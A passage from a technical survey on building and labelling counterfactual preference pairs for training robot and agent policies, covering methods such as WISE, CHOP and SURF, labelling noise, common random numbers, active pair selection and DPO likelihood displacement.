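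WISE predicts the result of each proposed action twice. It keeps a group of actions only if the average scores of the best and worst differ by at least 0.02, the two rounds rank the actions similarly, and the scores vary little between rounds. The policy then learns from the scores much as in GRPO, but only from the first chunk, which it chose in response to real camera images. The later, predicted images help score that chunk but are not used as training examples. Rollback, by contrast, also trains the policy on choices it made in predicted situations.

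As in Rollback, the policy proposes every alternative itself. The starting situation is also real, and the short horizon and consistency checks limit how far the predicted outcome can depart from what is physically possible. Two predictions can still agree because they share an error. Zhang and colleagues also don't update their world model with the policy's runs.

On five simulated tasks, WISE raised one robot policy's average success rate from 49.7 to 59.5 per cent, compared with 53.8 per cent for DPO. On a real robot, with four tasks and 20 trials of each, the rate rose from 60.0 to 77.5 per cent under normal conditions. With changes to the height of the work surface, the lighting, the surrounding objects or the wording of the instructions, it rose from 42.5 to 68.8 per cent.

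In a test on three of the simulated tasks, predicting at all 138 candidate moments took 11.45 hours of processor time and led to a success rate of 60.4 per cent. Predicting at only 28 moments selected by the network took 2.61 hours and led to 68.3 per cent. With 28 evenly spaced moments the rate was 61.1 per cent, and with 28 random moments it was 59.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many predictions add redundant or weak signals. They did not compare different horizons, so the benefit of stopping early is inferred from the general growth of prediction errors, not tested directly in WISE.

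### CHOP: altering a recorded path

Alternative paths can be constructed without a simulator. Seneviratne and colleagues built CHOP, a data set of altered driving paths, from existing robot recordings. It contains 187,920 scenes with four paths each. The first is the recorded path, and the next two are copies of it rotated left and right by random angles. For the fourth, an annotator says whether the robot should keep further left, further right or neither, and the program creates a longer or shorter path based on the answer.

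Four paths form six pairs, and the total of 1,127,520 comparisons is exactly six per scene. The total therefore seems to include the pairs that annotators marked "both bad" or "no preference", which Seneviratne and colleagues left out of training. Two of the eight annotators judged each scene, and they agreed 79.3 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.72. These figures imply chance agreement of about 26 per cent, so the annotators probably had all four answers to choose from when the researchers measured agreement. That makes 79.3 per cent more impressive than it would be with only two options.

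None of these paths is a sample from the policy. Even the recorded one usually comes from a person steering the robot remotely, whose choices may reflect delays or a shaky joystick. The policy may never produce anything like the rotated copies, and the four options may not include its typical mistakes.

The paths are also generated without checking whether a robot could follow them. Rotating a path preserves its length and curves, so on open ground a robot that could follow the original could often follow the copy. But the robot would have to start in a different direction, and a 20-degree rotation moves a point three metres ahead by about one metre, possibly into a wall. A path through a wall is harmless as the rejected side of a pair, because the label correctly marks it as worse, but if it is on the preferred side, the policy learns to imitate an impossible path.

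Seneviratne and colleagues used the comparisons in two ways. One method trains the policy to imitate the path that won the most comparisons in each scene. The other trains a reward model on all the pairs, then trains the policy to produce paths that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from its original output. The reward model gave the annotators' preferred path the higher score in 87.7 per cent of validation pairs.

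They trained three navigation policies in both ways and compared them with the same policies trained to imitate the recorded paths. The table shows the average changes.

| Measure | Imitating the preferred path | Training on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes: near-collisions | −49.7% | −53.1% |
| Recorded scenes: distance from the preferred path | −45.1% | −53.3% |
| Recorded scenes: clearance from obstacles | +19.8% | +23.3% |
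| Real robot: goals reached | +28.9 points | +35.6 points |
| Real robot: smallest clearance | +6.8% | +16.0% |
| Real robot: collisions or interventions | −46.4% | −80.1% |
| Real robot: share of path completed | +38.7% | +42.9% |

The policies behind these averages improved by very different amounts. Imitating the preferred paths reduced near-collisions by 63 per cent for one policy and by 26 per cent for another. The results on recorded scenes come from 25 recordings that the researchers kept out of training, but in these tests the policy only draws a path over a recorded image. The trials on a four-legged robot are stronger evidence, because the robot had to follow its own paths past fixed and moving obstacles.

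The imitation experiment isolates the value of the alternatives well because both versions of each policy trained on the same images and differed only in the path they imitated. The experiment does not test whether paths from the policy itself would have worked better. Another weakness is that the reward model learned from recorded paths and simple variations of them, but during policy training it scores whatever paths the policy produces, which may have shapes that no annotator judged. The penalty limits how far the policy can move towards such shapes.

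### Minimal edits and nearby recordings

In PRIMT, a language model makes the alterations. It takes a trajectory from a labelled pair and looks for the smallest edit that should reverse the preference, and a verification step follows. Small edits are attractive because they narrow down what the label can refer to. If a reward model adds up step rewards and the edit changes only the steps in a set $E$, the difference in score is

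$$R(\tau) - R(\tau') = \sum_{t \in E} \big[\, r(s_t, a_t) - r(s'_t, a'_t) \,\big]$$

so everything outside $E$ cancels, including steps after the change as well as before it. This is more precise than branching, where everything after the branch point can differ.

Changing one step of a trajectory rarely leaves the later steps unaffected. If an edit moves the gripper five centimetres to the left at one step and leaves the next step as it was, the gripper has to jump back. A robot that wipes the plate takes longer, so every later step must shift too. An edit can reverse the preference and still describe a sequence that no robot could carry out, so verifying the preference does not show that the alternative is possible. A small edit can also be unlikely under the policy. Changing "place peach" to "wipe plate" alters a single action, but the policy may almost never choose to wipe the plate.

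Retrieving a better trajectory from a recorded data set, as Krieger and colleagues do in Counterfactual Transport Flows, avoids impossible movements. However, the actions come from whichever policy produced the data, so the current policy may be unlikely to choose them. If the data set contains no better run nearby, the program must either go without a pair or accept a more distant match, which brings in more differences unrelated to the decision.

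## Labelling the added pairs

The agent can't learn from a generated pair until a label marks one trajectory as better. The label can come from the measured outcome of each trajectory, a person, a language model acting as a judge, or the current reward model's predictions.

| Source | Cost of one more label | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Measured outcome | Computing time to run the continuations, plus a check of the result | Luck, faulty checks, and mistakes or corrections later in the run |
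| Human judge | Seconds for a short clip, far longer for a long transcript | Slips and disagreement between people |
| Model judge | One or more model calls | Consistent mistakes, which repetition does not remove |
| Current reward model | Almost nothing | Repetition of what the model already has wrong |

### Measured outcomes

A program that can check whether a task succeeded can label pairs without asking anyone, but the check may be wrong. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts marked more than 1,300 runs by agents that operate websites for success, side effects and needless repetition. Rule-based checks tended to reject valid runs. If both sides of a pair succeed by different routes and the rule recognises only one, the label is wrong, and repeating the check gives the same wrong label.

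Chance is the other common source of labelling error, and running more continuations of each action reduces it. With three possible actions and up to 200 continuations of each, Fürnkranz and colleagues could use a significance test to label 63 per cent of pairs in the pole-balancing task and 35 per cent in the car task. With nine actions, these figures fell to 54 and 28 per cent because neighbouring levels of force had nearly the same effect. For outcomes without a numerical value, they used a sign test, which counts how often each action does better. This test is more conservative, so it leaves more pairs unlabelled.

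### How much luck a label contains

Suppose runs have 20 steps, each step adds independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1 to the return, and the choice at issue is worth 2. If $D$ is the measured difference in return between the better side and the worse one, the label is right with probability

$$P(D > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(D)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two separate runs contain 40 noisy steps between them, so $\mathrm{Var}(D) = 40$ and the label is right 62 per cent of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Branching with four steps left removes the noise of the first 16 steps, because both sides share them.

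| Comparison | Variance of $D$ | Label is right | Steps simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate runs | $20 + 20 = 40$ | 62% | 40 |
| One branch, four noisy steps left | $4 + 4 = 8$ | 76% | 24 |
| Same branch point, four continuations averaged on each side | $8/4 = 2$ | 92% | 48 |
| One branch, shared draws with correlation 0.75 | $8 \times (1 - 0.75) = 2$ | 92% | 24 |

Labels that are right 76 per cent of the time are still useful in large numbers, because they favour the better action more often than the worse one. But the noise makes the difference between the two actions look smaller than it is. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to many such labels would score the better action about 1.2 higher, compared with 2.5 higher if the labels were right 92 per cent of the time.

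### When both sides can share their luck

In this example, sharing draws takes half as much simulation as averaging to reach the same precision. *Luck Is Not Skill* gives the general rule: if a fraction $\lambda$ of the variance in return comes from draws that the two sides share, independent draws need $1/(1-\lambda)$ times as many continuations to match the precision of shared draws. For $\lambda = 0.75$, they need four times as many.

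The effect can be much larger. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), a simulator replayed 32 saved moments with and without an agent's attempt to suppress a fire. Drawing the fire's behaviour separately for each replay, instead of sharing the draws, made the variance of the difference between the two replays 934 times as large. With separate draws, 46.9 per cent of the measured differences were negative, compared with none when the draws were shared, so a label from a single separately drawn pair would have counted against the agent's action almost half the time. But *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains, using an economic simulation, that sharing draws gains nothing over independent runs if the outcomes of the two sides are barely correlated.

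Sharing randomness between the two sides requires control over it, which rules out physical robots and live websites. Even in a simulator, reusing the random seed is often not enough. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains that a random number generator usually supplies its numbers in a fixed order, and each event takes the next one. Suppose the household robot wipes the plate, and the simulator uses a number to decide whether the cloth slips. In the original run, that number decided how firmly the robot gripped the peach, so the grip and every later event now get different numbers, even though the seed is the same.

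The remedy is to compute each draw from the seed and the identity of the event,

$$U_e = g(\text{seed}, \text{event}_e)$$

so that "first attempt to grip the peach" receives the same number on both sides whatever happened before. The cloth event occurs on only one side and has no counterpart. Buffalo and colleagues also describe a simple test: add a step that uses a random number but changes nothing else. If the outcome changes, the draws are out of line, although an unchanged outcome does not prove that they match.

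For agents that call software tools, *Luck Is Not Skill* identifies an event by the tool, the record it accesses and how many times the agent has made that call. It ignores the request's wording, so rephrasing the request cannot change whether the tool fails. The agent's own choices remain independent.

The two branches can also share random errors in the success check. If the check wrongly fails 10 per cent of correct results, independently for each branch, two correct branches receive different verdicts in $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18$ per cent of cases, and each of these creates a preference where there should be a tie. Using the same random draw for both branches prevents this, because two correct branches then pass or fail together.

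However, more accurate comparisons do not guarantee faster learning. When tools failed at random in the *Luck Is Not Skill* experiments, sharing draws raised an agent's final success rate by an average of 5.1 percentage points over three training runs, but did not meet the study's preregistered target for learning speed. With random grading errors, sharing draws made almost no difference. The agent learned through a form of GRPO, not from preference pairs.

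### The label depends on what the policy does next

Even a perfectly precise outcome label measures an action's value only under the current policy's later choices. Suppose action A earns a reward of 10 if the policy follows it up correctly and nothing otherwise, while action B always earns 5. If the policy follows up correctly with probability $q$, A is worth $10q$ on average. B is better at $q = 0.2$, where A is worth 2, but A becomes better once $q$ exceeds 0.5.

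A stored label of "B is better" can therefore become wrong even though the pair hasn't changed. Training on that label may also delay the improvement that would reverse it, because a policy trained to avoid A gets little practice at the steps that follow A. Branching again after A, and training the policy on those steps, avoids this problem.

If a program reuses labels, it should record which version of the policy produced the continuations, so that it can regenerate pairs that have gone out of date. Labels for late choices stay accurate longer than labels for early ones, because less of the policy's behaviour follows those choices. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) gives a related reason to keep this record, because without it a learner may attribute a difference to chance in the environment when it came from the policy's own later behaviour.

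Using a stronger model for the continuations causes the opposite problem. If an expert follows up A correctly 90 per cent of the time, A is worth 9 and the label favours it. A student that chooses A because of this label, but still follows up correctly only 20 per cent of the time, earns 2 on average instead of 5.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured this dependence in mathematical reasoning. They labelled individual steps by sampling eight continuations and calling a step correct if at least one reached the right answer. These labels agreed with human ones only 61 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on which of seven models generated the continuations. The method labelled a wrong step correct if any continuation repaired the mistake and reached the right answer, and it labelled a correct step wrong if all eight continuations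 failed.

Xie and colleagues treat such cases as noise because they want to know whether the step itself is correct. A preference pair meant to improve the current policy should instead reflect the expected result, which barely drops when the policy reliably repairs a mistake. Its label therefore has to compare success rates. The rule that one success in eight is enough has the same weakness as CausalFlow's score. Actions that succeed 25 and 75 per cent of the time would usually both pass, and the pair would end in a tie.

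### People and models as judges

If judges assess the action itself, or imagine how it might turn out, without running anything, it is less clear which follow-up the label assumes. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two older methods that interpret human feedback differently. TAMER treats it as the value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards, while COACH treats it as the action's advantage under the agent's current policy. In the example above, a person who knows the right follow-up might prefer A from the start. That label would not go out of date, but following it would lower the agent's return until the agent had learned the follow-up.

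*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares outcome, model and human labels for training a model to score each step of a solution. The outcome labels came from eight continuations per step, and the model labels came from a 72-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how well the trained scorers found the first wrong step in a solution, or recognised that there was none, and how often the solution they chose from eight had the right answer. F1 here combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

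| Labels | Solutions | F1, school problems | F1, olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | F1, average of four sets | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Outcome labels worked best on the easy problems, probably because the outcome is a fairer test of a step when the model seldom fails later. On hard problems, the judge's labels were much better. Outcome and judge labels can be compared directly because both used the same solutions, whereas the human labels came from a separate data set. The order reverses in the last column, but the differences there are at most one point, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2.

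Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the outcome labels and the judge placed the error at the same step. About 40 per cent of the data remained, and a scorer trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. SafeBranch's judge filter likewise uses a language model to check pairs from another source. Xie and colleagues used the judge only to find continuations in which the model explicitly corrected the step at issue, and they stopped counting these as evidence that the step was right. Agreement with the human labels rose to 67–71 per cent.

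Specific questions also help with long runs. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) evaluates agents that operate a computer for up to hundreds of steps. Its model judges decided which subgoal each step served, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the agent made progress on it, and whether the agent completed it. Cohen's kappa between the judges and human annotators was at least 0.85 on all four questions, but only after extensive work on the judges' design. These questions concern single steps, so the result does not show that the judges would choose correctly between two continuations.

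Agreement figures for preferences depend heavily on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and two language models compared research ideas. Human annotators gave the same verdict in only 44 per cent of cases but contradicted each other in only 10 per cent, because one of them often declared a tie. Each model agreed with people in about 64 per cent of cases and with the other model in 82 per cent. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, since they may share a bias. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if the model's verdict changed with the order, which removes any preference for the idea shown first.

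### SURF: labels from the reward model itself

The easiest labels to obtain are pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions used as training data. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) applied them to preference learning for simulated robots. The method trains a reward model on a few labelled pairs, then draws more pairs of segments from the agent's stored experience. If the reward model gives one segment a probability above a threshold $c$ of being better, the method adds the pair to the training data with that segment labelled as the preferred one. *SURF* set $c$ to 0.99 or 0.999, which under the Bradley-Terry model requires a score lead of 4.6 or 6.9.

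They combine this with temporal cropping. From each pair of segments, the program cuts two shorter pieces of equal length at random positions and keeps the label. The lengths must match because the score is a sum over steps. If $\tau_1$ is the segment the model favours and primes mark the cropped pieces, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled}} - w\,\operatorname{mean}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[\hat P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) > c\big]\,\log \hat P(\tau'_1 \succ \tau'_2)\Big)$$

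where $w$ is the weight of the pseudo-labelled pairs, which Park and colleagues set to 1. With counterfactual pairs, cropping needs more care. If a piece leaves out the steps that make one side better, the label no longer fits it.

On a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF with 400 labelled pairs matched an agent that learned from the true reward. PEBBLE, which SURF builds on, needed 2,500 pairs to do the same. With the same number of labels, SURF did better than PEBBLE on all six manipulation tasks and all three walking and running tasks. On one walking task with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and using both worked best.

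Results on that task were worse with a threshold of 0.95. They were also slightly worse when each training batch contained seven times as many unlabelled as labelled pairs, and Park and colleagues suspect that the model then overfits to the unlabelled pairs. All labels came from a program that knew the true reward and made no mistakes, so the experiments do not show how well SURF works when people mislabel pairs. SURF's pairs were also not counterfactual. Two continuations from the same state often have similar scores, so a threshold of 0.99 would exclude many counterfactual pairs.

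### How pseudo-labels confirm mistakes

*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes confirmation bias as wrong pseudo-labels reinforcing the errors of the model that produced them. Without cropping, the loss on a pair that the model already ranks with probability $\hat P$ pushes the score difference further in the same direction, with a gradient of magnitude $1 - \hat P$. At 99 per cent confidence this gradient is small, but it never favours the opposite ranking. Pseudo-labels can therefore improve the model only through their effect on other pairs or on cropped versions of the same pair, where the model is less certain.

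Suppose the household robot's reward model has wrongly learned to score shorter runs higher. It labels the run that skips wiping the plate as the better one, with high confidence, and training on that pair makes it more confident in the error. Raising the confidence threshold for added pairs doesn't help, because the wrong label already has high confidence.

More data does not solve the problem either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses labels set by the most common answer among several attempts. It separates sampling error from cases where the policy's most common answer is wrong. If a policy gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right one otherwise, the majority of five attempts is wrong 68 per cent of the time, and the majority of 25 attempts 85 per cent.

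*LEASE* (2024), which learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, keeps a pseudo-label only if the model is confident and a separate measure of its uncertainty is low. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) applies pseudo-labels to single answers, calling an answer good if its score exceeds a threshold. It proves that a suitable threshold exists if the model already separates good and bad answers by a wide enough margin. However, a single threshold compares answers to different prompts, so they don't share a starting point as the two sides of a counterfactual pair do.

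*PerSPL* (2026), a recent successor that learns the preferences of individual users, changes the training cycle. SURF predicts its pseudo-labels afresh at every training step and takes the model's probability at face value. PerSPL works in rounds:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled comparisons only.
2. Use the same labelled comparisons to calibrate its confidence for each user.
3. Assign pseudo-labels to the unlabelled pairs that pass the confidence rule, and keep these labels fixed for the next round.
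4. Reset the reward model to random parameters, train it on both kinds of labels, and recalibrate it on the labelled comparisons.
5. Replace all the pseudo-labels and repeat from step 4.

Resetting the parameters between rounds stops the model from carrying its errors over directly, although the pseudo-labels can still pass them on. Calibrating on labelled comparisons adjusts the model's confidence to match its accuracy on them. If the model assigns 99 per cent confidence to a group of labelled pairs but is right about only 80 per cent of them, calibration can lower its confidence to about 80 per cent. This correction holds for generated pairs only if the model makes similar errors on them.

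A reward model's predictions can also replace labels from another source. After the judge had removed misleading continuations, Xie and colleagues trained a step scorer and replaced a label with the scorer's prediction wherever the two differed by more than a set amount. They then retrained the scorer and repeated the process. Its average F1 for finding errors was 30.4 with the original outcome labels, 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after relabelling. The method assumes that most labels are already right, so a large difference is more likely to come from a bad label than a bad prediction. If the labels contained a systematic error, the scorer would learn to reproduce it instead of correcting it.

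## Which pairs teach the learner something

A pair can have the right label and still teach the learner almost nothing. If the household robot wipes the plate with a cloth in one continuation and a sponge in the other, the person's choice reveals little about what matters. If one continuation ends with a clean plate and the other with a smashed one, the reward model could already have predicted which one the person would choose.

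### How much one comparison reveals

Under the Bradley-Terry model, we can calculate what a comparison is worth before anyone labels it. Suppose the score of a trajectory is a weighted sum of features, $R(\tau) = w^\top \phi(\tau)$. The features $\phi(\tau)$ might record whether the robot wiped the plate and how far it travelled, and the learner has to estimate the weights $w$. Let $d = \phi(\tau_1) - \phi(\tau_2)$ be the difference in features and $p = \sigma(w^\top d)$ the probability that $\tau_1$ wins. If $\ell$ is 1 when $\tau_1$ wins and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to $w$ is $(\ell - p)\,d$. The variance of this gradient is the Fisher information of the comparison:

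$$\mathcal{I} = p(1-p)\, d\, d^\top$$

The total information is the sum of the information from each independent comparison, and its inverse approximates the variance of the estimated weights. The table shows this calculation for a single feature with a true weight of 1.

| Difference $d$ | Chance that the better side wins | Information | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
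| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 | about 40,000 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.34 | about 300 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | about 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | about 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | about 22,000 |

A pair teaches the learner little if its two trajectories are nearly identical or if the preferred one is obvious in advance. The pair with the most uncertain outcome is not the most informative. At $d = 0.1$, the outcome is close to 50/50 for any plausible weight, so the answer barely distinguishes one weight from another.

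With several features, the product $d\,d^\top$ also determines which feature weights a pair gives information about. If both continuations travel the same distance and only one includes a wipe, the label provides information about the weight on wiping but none about the weight on distance, however many such pairs are labelled. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, therefore choose a whole batch of pairs at once by maximising the determinant of the summed information matrix. The determinant is zero if any direction in feature space remains untested, so this rule, called D-optimal design, favours pairs that are varied and moderately hard to predict.

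Shen and colleagues applied the rule to language models, using the last hidden layer of the reward model as the features. They compared eight selection rules on two data sets of conversations, with responses from three language models and labels from another reward model. The reward model learned most from each label, and the results were most stable, with D-optimal selection and a variant that also counts earlier labels. Both did better than choosing the pairs closest to 50 per cent or those with the largest predicted difference in score.

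Shen and colleagues found that, in most cases, the reward model learned faster from comparisons between answers to different prompts than from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Answers to different prompts differ in more ways, which makes $d$ larger and more varied. Counterfactual pairs share a starting point, which deliberately removes most of these differences. A reward model therefore loses some information, but each label bears on one decision. DPO requires a shared context, because the constant $Z(x)$ cancels only then. The labels in this experiment came from a program that could score any two answers on one scale, which people may find harder to do.

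A neural reward model has no fixed features, but the same weighting applies. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) derives it by replacing $d$ with the difference between the gradients of the two scores. Either way, $p$ has to come from the current model, which may be wrong. If the robot's reward model gives a 99 per cent probability that skipping the wipe is better, then $p(1-p)$ is only about 0.01 and the pair ranks low, even though a person's answer would correct a serious mistake.

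### Disagreement between reward models

Training several reward models and looking for pairs on which they disagree can expose some of these mistakes. Suppose three models give the first continuation a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being preferred. At least two of them are wrong, and a label helps to show which. If all three give 50 per cent, they rate the continuations as about equally good, and the label mostly records chance. A rule that selects pairs only by how close the average prediction is to 50 per cent would treat both cases the same.

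Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the labelled pairs. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and asked people to label the ones with the highest variance across the three models' predictions. On some tasks, the agent performed better when pairs were chosen at random instead. They describe the variance as a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each label would improve the agent.

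Results for language models were also disappointing. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested a 417-million-parameter reward model and found that neither ensemble variance nor two other selection rules significantly outperformed random choice, although the set-up may have understated the benefit. A known problem is that when the models in an ensemble disagree about one kind of situation, the variance rule selects many versions of it, and labels after the first few add little. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) counters this by also rewarding variety among the selected prompts. The risk is greater with counterfactual pairs, because ten branches from one state may all teach the learner the same thing.

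An ensemble doesn't have to take much compute. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) places several small networks on top of a single frozen language model and uses the standard deviation of their scores to measure uncertainty. But the networks all use the same features, so if those features don't encode whether a plate is dirty, the networks will give similar scores that are all wrong.

### When the outcomes seldom differ

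Pairs labelled by success or failure run into a different limit: one side has to succeed and the other has to fail. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, eight independent runs include at least one of each with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This probability is 0.99 at $p = 0.5$, 0.34 at $p = 0.05$ and 0.08 at $p = 0.01$. It is 0.34 again at $p = 0.95$, so pairs also become scarce as the policy masters a task. When a hard task does yield pairs, they usually depend on a single success. One success and seven failures make seven pairs, all with the same preferred trajectory.

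Branching reduces the supply further. Let $V$ be the success rate once the prefix is known, which varies from one prefix to another and averages $p$. The variance of the outcome then splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[V(1-V)] + \mathrm{Var}(V)$$

In the earlier example, where half of all prefixes lead to success 90 per cent of the time and the rest 10 per cent, the equation becomes $0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16$. Two separate runs have different outcomes with probability $2 \times 0.25$, or 50 per cent, compared with $2 \times 0.09$, or 18 per cent, for two branches from one prefix. Eight branches include both a success and a failure 57 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for eight separate runs. Branching gives up the pairs whose outcomes differ because of their prefixes, which a shared prefix is meant to exclude. A program can recover some of the loss by branching where a few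 trial continuations suggest that $V$ is near one half.

A reward model can also learn from ties. If it gives one side a 90 per cent chance of winning and the label is a tie, training pulls the two scores together. Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as they were not too common. The standard DPO loss can't use ties, so programs that train with DPO usually discard them.

### Choosing pairs from a pool

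Graded scores can yield pairs even when every run at a task fails. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used such scores to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. The agent first learned to imitate successful runs by stronger models, then produced several runs of its own for each task. A language model scored every run for logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality. The researchers paired each of the two best runs with each of the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task. They dropped pairs with equal scores and kept about 21,000.

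DPO on these pairs improved the agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 percentage points. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the score rose from 47.6 to 51.5 per cent. Whole-trajectory pairs like these failed completely in SafeBranch's household tasks, so the form of the pair does not determine the result by itself. Zhou and colleagues report no comparison with other ways of pairing the same attempts, so it remains unclear whether choosing the extremes helped.

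Choosing extremes widens the contrast between the two sides and raises the quality of the preferred one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated these effects for single answers by an 8-billion-parameter language model. They collected five answers to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They then held one side of the pairs fixed, varied the other, and measured the trained model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general conversation.

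When the preferred answer was always the best of the five, the choice of rejected answer had little effect. On the larger of two data sets, with 41,633 prompts, the score was 36.5 when the rejected answer was the worst and 33.6 when it was the second best. Changing the preferred answer had a larger effect. With the worst answer always rejected, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the preferred answer improved from second worst to best. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

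Improving the preferred answer while keeping the rejected one fixed also widens the gap between them, so this test does not fully separate the effect of the preferred answer's quality from the effect of the gap. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more data sets, some of which have the same preferred answers but different gaps.

| Average quality of the preferred answer | Average gap to the rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 |
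|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The quality of the preferred answer mattered more than the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. When the preferred answers were identical, a wider gap added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. When the gaps were similar, better preferred answers added 8.7 and 7.1 points. Quality and gap changed by different amounts, but the result also holds per unit. Each unit of quality added 2.3 to 4.0 points, while each unit of gap added less than 1.

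The theory behind the result describes the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of preferred answers and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones. If the two sides of each pair are independent draws, then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If an answer hardly ever appears on the preferred side, the ratio of its preferred to its rejected frequency is near zero whether it makes up 5 or 20 per cent of the rejected side. Changing the rejected answers therefore makes little difference unless it affects answers that also occur among the preferred ones. Pan and colleagues also show that if the preferred answers stay fixed and the current policy supplies the rejected ones, DPO with a small $\beta$ comes close to imitating the preferred answers. When they tested this prediction on the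 larger data set, DPO scored 37.6 and imitation 35.8.

The finding is a reason to focus on improving the preferred side when generating counterfactual pairs. If every attempt at a task fails, the preferred side of a graded pair is only the least bad failure. But the finding may not carry over to trajectories, because the experiments used single answers to chat prompts, where imitating a good answer teaches most of what there is to learn. Pan and colleagues also found that the source of the rejected answers mattered more than their quality. Replacing a tenth of the data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model itself raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred answers were good, and from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

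### What the shared prefix cancels

The steps before the branch point cancel in the DPO loss, and so do the reference policy's probabilities for them. If $c$ is the shared prefix and $u^+$ and $u^-$ are the continuations, the quantity inside the loss, called the margin, is therefore

$$M = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(u^+ \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u^+ \mid x, c)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(u^- \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u^- \mid x, c)}\right]$$

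This holds for a prefix of any length. Training can still shift the probabilities of the choices in the prefix, because all choices depend on the same network.

Matching steps after the branch point do not cancel, because their contexts differ. Suppose the robot closes the fridge in both trajectories, but wipes the plate first in only the preferred one. The margin then contains $\log \pi_\theta(\text{close} \mid \text{wiped})$ with a plus sign and $\log \pi_\theta(\text{close} \mid \text{not wiped})$ with a minus sign. Training makes the robot less likely to close the fridge when it has forgotten to wipe the plate, although closing the fridge is right in both cases. Cutting the pair off soon after the branch point avoids much of this problem. Chen and colleagues do this when they teach agents to call or skip a skill.

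### Likelihood displacement

Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while the preferred action becomes less likely. Suppose wiping the plate is preferred to placing the peach, and the robot wipes 5 per cent of the time and places 90 per cent of the time. After training, it does each 3 per cent of the time and something else the remaining 94 per cent. The odds of wiping against placing have risen from 1:18 to 1:1, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.56.

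Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. A single training step shows when it happens. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. DPO moves the parameters by $\eta c\,(g^+ - g^-)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c = \beta\sigma(-M)$ is the weight of the pair. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the preferred response changes by

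$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx \eta c\,\big(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-\big)$$

Training on a preference pair promotes the preferred response and suppresses the rejected one, but the suppression can also lower the preferred response's probability. This side effect outweighs the promotion when the two responses' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is sufficiently longer. If it is twice as long, a cosine similarity above 0.5 is enough. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026) gives this analysis for video generators trained on pairs of nearly identical trajectories.

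The side effect comes from shared parameters. If a softmax policy had a separate trainable logit for every action in every state, the bracket would equal $1 - \pi(y^+) + \pi(y^-)$, which is always positive. A language model instead encodes the context as a hidden embedding $h$ and scores each token $z$ by the inner product of $h$ with that token's vector $W_z$. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which changes the scores of all tokens.

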